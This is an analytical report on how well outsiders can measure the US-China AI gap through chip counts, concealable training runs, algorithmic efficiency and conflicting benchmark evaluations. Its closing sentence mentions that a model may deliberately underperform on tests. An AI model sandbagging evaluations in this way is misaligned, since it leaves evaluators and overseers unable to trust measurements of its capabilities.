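Estimating the number of installed chips avoids some of these problems. An analyst can estimate a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment and electrical connections, then divide that by the power each chip needs. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

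But analysts can only measure sites they know about. Epoch's dataset of large clusters covered only about 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025, according to the website *US vs China*. The clusters it listed then had computing power equivalent to 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 110,000 in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

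The sales data are much more complete, since they cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They leave out smaller makers, but ChinaTalk's figures suggest that the smaller Chinese makers account for only about 1% of the world total. It is therefore easier to estimate how many chips exist than to work out which buildings they are in.

Measured by compute alone, the United States is still fairly certain to be ahead of China. A 72% share of 20 million H100e would give it about 14 million, three times ChinaTalk's highest estimate for China. The gap in production is even wider, and Epoch expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

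### Could a large training run go unseen?

A national total doesn't show how much compute went into a particular model. For that, analysts use a simple formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

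California's AI safety law, SB 53, begins to cover a developer at a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The developer would need about 32,000 of these chips to complete the run in that time.

The largest training run with a public estimate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Our World in Data. Under the same assumptions, it would have taken 300,000 H100s, or about 120,000 B200s, for 90 days. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it used more than 100,000 GPUs, but the estimate may be partly based on that statement. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer doesn't publish its training compute, hardware details are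 one of the main inputs to Epoch's estimate.

About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Epoch doesn't adjust the existing figures for numerical precision, so an 8-bit run and a 16-bit run can have the same FLOP total even though the 8-bit run needs much less hardware.

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could probably go unseen in a country as large as China. At 0.7 kilowatts per H100e, the 32,000 chips needed would draw about 22 megawatts, which is not a conspicuous load for a data centre. They would make up about 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. Epoch's high and low estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100e, enough for 40 such runs at once. A developer could use only 8,000 chips by spreading the work over a year.

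The developer could use part of a known data centre for the run instead of a secret building. If the data centre normally serves customers, a satellite image would look the same. Outsiders would have to rely on ordinary espionage, and might still hear about it from an employee, a supplier or an intercepted message. A run the size of Astra's would be harder to conceal, since it would need about 200 megawatts for the same 90 days.

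### What the chips are doing

Outsiders know even less about how companies divide their chips between research, training and serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, imagine a laboratory that uses 64% of its compute for research into more capable models and 19% for serving customers. It then switches to 19% for that research and 51% for customers. The compute used for that research falls by more than two-thirds, while the laboratory's chips and buildings stay the same.

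Epoch AI cautions that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The five largest American cloud and internet companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, but much of it isn't used to train frontier models. Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that laboratories disclose how they allocate their compute. Outsiders don't have the access needed to check such disclosures.

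### Chips in one country, users in another

Computing power is harder to assign to a country than a warhead is. A warhead in a silo in North Dakota belongs to the United States, but a chip in a Malaysian data centre may belong to a Singaporean company and be used to train a model for engineers in Hangzhou. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, and ChinaTalk's figures give a similar proportion.

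Rented computing power is the hardest part to estimate. American cloud providers own about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e, and they don't publish how much of that Chinese customers use. When ChinaTalk asked the four largest providers, none would give a percentage. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could narrow the figure only to between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. At the upper limit, Chinese companies would be using more than half of the world's AI compute. The published data don't rule that out, though nobody seems to believe it.

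Rented chips also make national totals harder to compare. If a Chinese company rents a chip in an American company's data centre in Malaysia, that chip could count towards the United States by ownership, Malaysia by location and China by use. Adding up totals that follow different rules would count the same chip more than once.

Until late 2026 this kind of rental was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Licence applications could give American officials their first systematic record of who rents what. But the record would cover only customers whose identity the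 cloud provider knew and reported, and smugglers already use front companies to buy chips.

Tracking the hardware would not solve this either. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses methods that would let regulators verify where a chip is. These methods could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was really in Shenzhen, but not that someone in Shenzhen was remotely using a chip in Malaysia.

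### Anthropic's small training runs

On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. This gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. Public estimates for these models had typically been too high.

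Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some of the models had used far less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs. He argued that compute had tracked frontier progress less closely than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. Ranking developers by the size of their training runs could therefore put Anthropic well below its real position.

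McCandlish's proposed remedy would mean counting smaller runs, which are harder for outsiders to find. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so that the law doesn't miss capable models. By the formula above, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 3,200 chips for 90 days and draws a little over 2 megawatts. A domestic regulator can require companies to report runs that small, but a foreign government has little chance of detecting them from a distance.

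The disclosure caused alarm on the forum LessWrong, because many proposals for international agreements on AI depend on monitoring large clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for such proposals. One of them, called Plan A, would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances, on the theory that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, publishing the advances would help the people nobody is monitoring. Another commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

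Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training compute on the forum, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and algorithms discovered since then make training three times as efficient, a newcomer would need 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match it and more to match its successors. On this view, monitoring can still work if the dangerous capabilities appear only in models that need very large training runs.

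Nesov is right about the wording, but the run in his own example, at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, is already small enough to hide from monitors. Further improvements in algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute) would shrink the run needed for the same capability. Nesov also guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models on about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, then cut this to about 25,000 after the disclosure. If someone who follows the subject closely can be wrong by a factor of two about an American company that publishes a good deal, estimates for secretive Chinese laboratories could be further off.

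Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments, most of which never become products. Anthropic's spending fits this view. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $200 million, or 2% of that quarter's bill. The rest paid for serving customers, experiments and other training.

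A secret project with 32,000 chips might therefore have enough compute to repeat a known training method but not to discover the next one. For the same reason, a country's stock of chips is better evidence of its future research than of its current models. The American lead in chips is larger than most of the errors in counting them, but a Chinese laboratory with better algorithms could still have the better model.

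## Can outsiders measure a rival's algorithmic progress?

A laboratory with fewer chips can compete through algorithmic efficiency, which means getting more capability out of each chip. If a new method produces an equally capable model with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain, measured relative to a base year. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with methods six times as efficient as those of 2024 counts as 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2024 terms, because a developer with 2024 methods would have needed that much to match it. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, since the definition in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also covers better training data.

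Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same performance. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same compute to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year between the two models, based on how scores rose with compute across OpenAI's other models.

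Comparing two models can also give an implausible estimate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that difference came from a month of algorithmic progress, the same rate over a year would improve efficiency by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. xAI was probably just using its compute less efficiently than OpenAI.

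### The sixfold estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid such accidents by using many more models. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that, for a fixed training method, capability rises in line with the logarithm of training compute:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here C is capability, F is training FLOP, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To estimate k they needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe, and they found enough data in only three families, all generations of Meta's Llama. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for each leading model, and it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

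$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The weak point is k, because it sits inside the exponent and comes from a dozen models made by one company.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A gain of 1 means no progress, so the full range runs from no progress to a fiftyfold gain a year. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, their central estimate would be closer to fivefold a year.

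Older estimates were mostly lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered 2012 to 2023, estimated about threefold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold, but for a slightly different quantity: the yearly fall in the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability level. Epoch AI's essay estimates tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. These estimates aren't independent, since several use Epoch's figures for training compute.

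### What an eightfold lead in chips is worth

If China has only the 1.8 million H100 equivalents at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range, the American lead in chips is about eightfold. Suppose an American laboratory also puts eight times as much compute into a training run as its Chinese rival. The rival can match it in effective compute if its methods are eight times as efficient. At a rate of progress of g-fold a year, that is a research lead of

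$$t = \frac{\ln 8}{\ln g}$$

years. At sixfold a year, t is 1.2 years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Research lead that cancels eight times the compute |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.9 years |
| 6-fold | 1.2 years |
| 10-fold | 11 months |
| 50-fold | 6 months |

The rival has to be 1.2 years ahead of the American laboratory in research, or make a single discovery worth as much, and satellites would show neither. Waiting 1.2 years isn't enough, because the American laboratory's methods improve too. Smaller secrets also matter. If methods improve sixfold a year, a four-month lead is worth as much as 1.8 times the compute.

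The table's top and bottom rows are the ends of Epoch AI's 80% range. So even an analyst who knew exactly how many chips each side had used couldn't tell whether offsetting the difference would take six months of research progress or three years.

The rate may also be changing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. The size of the change is much less certain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and dropping to 1.4 when the data include other laboratories' models. Small changes in pace have large effects. If the yearly rise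 in b doubled, a sixfold gain would become 36-fold, and seven months of research would cancel the eightfold lead.

### Methods that work better at scale

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by taking a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replacing its components with older ones. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Together they made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, whereas the 2024 estimate of threefold a year implied a gain of about 22,000 times over the same period.

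Most of the missing progress seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, and found that the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolated that, at the scale of 2023 training runs, the switch to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Developers also learned to divide their compute better between making models bigger and giving them more data. These two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

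This is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. The 2023 runs were over 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also relied on other people's estimates of the effect of better data. The exact factors could easily be wrong, but the advantage did grow within the experiments.

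If the result holds, a measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A developer might discover nothing new and just train larger models each year using the same mixture-of-experts design, a Transformer in which only part of the network processes each word. Its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

For rivals with unequal hardware, this means that hardware and algorithmic efficiency are not really independent factors in effective compute. A published method could multiply effective compute by four for a laboratory with enormous training runs, but only by two for one with small runs. The laboratory with more hardware would then have a larger advantage than the chip counts suggest, and its rival would need a longer research lead than the table gives to make up the difference.

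Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion from scale is small if a company compares methods only a year or so apart. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. Part of that gain came from the larger run, which the company could correct for by retraining with the 2026 methods on only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match the result, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

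Davidson is guessing how companies do this calculation, and asks them to publish the data. An outsider can't do either version, because both require the company's records of how its old methods performed at different scales.

### Better data or better models?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested how much of the gain in training efficiency came from better data and how much from better model recipes. They took public model recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2, and public collections of training text from the same years. They trained old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per run, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, six years of better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes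 had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below Ho and colleagues' sixfold. The experiment left out the later stages of training, the source of many recent gains, and it could use only public methods. Its runs were also ten million times smaller than one of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Patel and Han warn that better data may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good. They also think better model recipes mattered mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, since large runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. A test at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP would miss most of that benefit.

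Still, if data accounts for even half of the gains in frontier models, a rival's efficiency is harder to judge. Anyone with a copy of a model can examine its architecture, but the files don't include the training text or the rules the developer used to filter it.

### Secrets that spread

The leading American laboratories reveal little about their methods. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Kaplan observes that laboratories rarely share even their pretraining loss, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains that loss curves reflect the quality of a company's data, architecture and algorithms. A new missile needs a factory and flight tests, but a better training algorithm can go straight into the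 next training run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists three ways that ideas get out of a laboratory: researchers change jobs, they gossip, and they work out what a competitor did from what it has made public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several other laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first such model. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a similar cycle in each era of language models, in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others reverse-engineer its advance.

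If secrets usually last for months, a rival is unlikely to build up a hidden research lead of 1.2 years. But competitors knew there was something to copy because o1 and AlphaFold 2 were public successes, and they would get no such signal if a rival found a way to train the same model for a third of the cost. Outsiders were still overestimating the size of Anthropic's training runs when the company corrected them in December 2026.

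Copying also takes time and money. A laboratory that learned a competitor's method on release day might still need three months for a new training run. Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They wouldn't need to do this if they could copy complete training methods from competitors.

Outsiders can measure a model only after its developer has trained, tested and released it, and by then the developer's researchers may have moved on to better methods. Outsiders also need to know how much compute the training took. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for its reasoning model R1, compared with a speculative 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1. R1 came out within months of o1 and performed nearly as well on some benchmarks, so DeepSeek appears to have used compute about ten times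 as efficiently.

Six months of progress at sixfold a year would explain only a factor of 2.4. DeepSeek may have had unusually good methods, or it may have saved compute by training on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Or the figure for o1 may be wrong, since it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute to teach it to reason. If the true figure was half as large, DeepSeek's apparent advantage was fivefold.

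Estimates of the general rate have the same gap in their data. They leave out many proprietary models because nobody has a good figure for those models' training compute. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the writer concedes this weakness but expects that it makes the estimate too low. The missing models include many of the leading American ones, whose efficiency a Chinese analyst would most want to know.

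### What open Chinese models reveal

American analysts have more evidence about Chinese models. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its files show the network's design and number of parameters. DeepSeek has also published important methods, including MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that requires less compute.

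With one more number, outsiders can estimate the compute for pretraining from a standard approximation:

$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens of training data}$$

R1 has 37 billion active parameters, which are the parameters it uses for each token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and pretraining it on 30 trillion takes twice as much. The number of tokens isn't in the model's files, so outsiders depend on the developer to report it truthfully. This estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, failed experiments, and the compute used for any stronger model that supplied training data.

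An open model therefore shows what a Chinese laboratory could do at the time of training, and sets a minimum for what the laboratory can do now. The laboratory may have kept a better method for its next model.

A new Chinese method would have to be very good to offset the American lead in hardware. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect laboratories with little compute to innovate faster than those with a lot. Scarcity pushes them to look for savings, but testing ideas takes compute, and OpenAI and Google developed many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models. American laboratories can also copy whatever Chinese ones publish and run it on more chips. Epoch concludes that better methods, copying and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though it doesn't rule this out.

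That conclusion relies heavily on what Chinese companies have chosen to publish, and they could publish less. By April 2026 Alibaba was already showing signs of moving towards closed releases.

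## Why do evaluations disagree about the size of the gap?

Outsiders can test a rival's finished models instead of studying its chips and methods, and this is easiest with open-weight models. But in spring 2026, two sets of tests gave very different results for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks its developer chose to report, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. In tests run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the AI testing body within the US government's standards agency, NIST, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

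### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public. The ARC Prize Foundation supplied a "semi-private" set of its ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI built the other, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

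In the tests where the model worked as an agent, using tools over many steps, CAISI gave every model the same supporting software and a fixed token budget. The budget was 1 million tokens for PortBench and the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test.

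CAISI then combined the results using item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. If model *i* has ability θ and task *j* has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures, so nobody has to decide beforehand which tasks are hard. CAISI's record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. CAISI weighted each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain.

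CAISI rates models on a scale like the one used in chess, where every additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each with a margin of error of about 28 points.

GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points multiplies its odds of success by 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, so it would succeed about 93% of the time. Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time.

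The difference on a whole benchmark is smaller, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If DeepSeek V4 has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest, it scores 50%. Multiplying its odds by 14 raises those chances to 99% and 61%, which gives GPT-5.5 a score of 80%. GPT-5.5 would score 93% if DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance on every task. On ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

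### One model, two rankings

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
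| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the first three benchmarks, which test hacking, unfamiliar puzzles and long programming jobs, and by no more than 7 on the other six. DeepSeek left the first three out of its own report. DeepSeek V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of the other six, so the developer's claim to be level with two-month-old American models is believable for the kinds of tasks those six test.

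Developers publish results that suit them. When Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, it published 35 benchmark scores, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

Another possible explanation is contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the test questions. DeepSeek V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench. That drop could be a sign of contamination, but it can't by itself show that DeepSeek trained on the answers, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%. Either both models had an unfair advantage on the public test, or PortBench is harder for models of this strength.

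### The grader's interest

Critics object that the US government found American models best on tests that only it can run, such as PortBench, so nobody in Beijing can reproduce the results. Testing AI agents also involves many small technical choices, and an evaluator who looks harder for bugs when an American model fails than when a Chinese one does could unintentionally tilt the results. A Chinese agency with its own private tests might reach the opposite conclusion.

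CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them based on results. This rules out dropping tests on which DeepSeek V4 did well, but it doesn't show that the set was neutral, because CAISI already knew something about where Chinese models were weak. In late 2025 it had found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%), but scored far lower on Cybench, a hacking test (40% against 73.5%). Anyone who had seen those results could predict that giving more weight to hacking would widen the gap.

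The set of domains tested also changes between evaluations. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four domains. For the May report it added abstract reasoning, in which DeepSeek V4 did badly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, again gives results for only four domains, without abstract reasoning.

The critics are right about PortBench, but the other two wide gaps are easier to check. A private foundation controls the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. CAISI's July report describes its hacking benchmark as public, so a Chinese laboratory could run DeepSeek V4 on it and publish the result. The laboratory would have good reason to do this, because CAISI estimated the 32% from only some of the tasks. Bias at CAISI could still have affected how it ran all three tests, but the bias would have to be large to produce gaps of more than 30 points, and CAISI matched DeepSeek's own figure on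 the one test it used as a check.

### What the percentages measure

Other 2026 figures make the gap look tiny. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The American model, Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

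That percentage has no real meaning, because Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, its predictions for each vote would stay the same, but the American lead would become 8%. It makes more sense to convert the 39 points into votes. By the chess formula, the American model would win about 56% of direct comparisons.

Although both scales are borrowed from chess, Arena's 39-point gap reflects how likely each model is to please a voter, while CAISI's 460-point gap reflects how likely each is to solve a task. If two models both answer an everyday question well, voters will split between them, even if only one can break into a computer. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena ratings by adapting their models to the site.

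Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June and about 3% by October, but neither ChinaTechNews nor China Daily explains what it is a percentage of. ChinaTechNews mentions the standings on LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, so the figure may be a shortfall in average test scores. If the American leader scores 80% and the Chinese leader scores 75.2%, the Chinese score is 6% (4.8 percentage points) lower. The Chinese model also fails 24% more often, which may matter more to someone who has to fix its mistakes.

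The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids percentages. It combines many benchmarks into one score, using a version of IRT with an extra term. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability C has an expected score on benchmark *b* of

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma(\alpha_b[C - D_b])$$

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how sharply it separates models of similar ability. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points.

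A percentage gap on one benchmark is a poor guide to the gap on another because benchmarks have different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on Epoch's scale, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same difference in capability looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

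Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or about four months, since January. This figure compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, and it averages over a longer period than CAISI's. Epoch AI also estimates from the index that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, close to CAISI's eight.

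ECI scores are quite uncertain. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, with a 90% interval from 148.8 to 157.2, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. The gap between the central estimates is 7.4 points, but it could be anywhere from 1.6 to 16.2 points depending on where each score falls within its interval. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, whose scores are comparable with ECI scores only if both indices use the same fixed points and much the same benchmarks.

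### Errors inside the tests

CAISI's table can also produce a wide range of percentage gaps, depending on how one averages it.

| Method of averaging | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Shortfall relative to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six benchmarks with narrow gaps | 91.8% | 87.8% | 4% |
| All nine benchmarks, weighted equally | 86.6% | 72.1% | 17% |
| The five domains, weighted equally | 83.1% | 63.1% | 24% |

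Using all nine benchmarks is more informative than using six, but there is no single correct weight for mathematics relative to hacking, because the weight depends on what one wants the models for.

Saturation narrows the gap between the averages. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them, and the three mathematics tests are close to that point. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth about 3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 might be far better than DeepSeek V4 at research mathematics without scoring much higher on these tests. Epoch reduces this effect by including a model in the ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

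Faulty questions also matter most when scores are near the maximum, because they can then make up a large share of the remaining failures. Stanford HAI gives rates of invalid questions ranging from 2% on one benchmark to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 42% figure is probably misleading, because the chart's label, "Precision@50", suggests that it covers only the 50 questions a statistical method had flagged as most suspicious.

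The conditions of a test can matter as much as the model. GPT-5 scored 63% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's tests and about 73% according to Stanford HAI. That difference of about ten points is larger than the seven-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 on the same benchmark. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be low, probably because of its instructions, supporting software and token budget. Small changes in wording matter too. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from the developer that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5% to 10% lower.

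Giving every model the same conditions makes a comparison fairer, but evaluators still have to choose those conditions. CAISI gave models equal token budgets, while a buyer might prefer equal spending, which could let a cheaper model make more attempts. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In the July evaluation, CAISI also switched off some of the safeguards on the leading American models to measure their full ability, so their scores describe stronger systems than the public could use. Scores can also understate a model's ability if it deliberately underperforms on tests.

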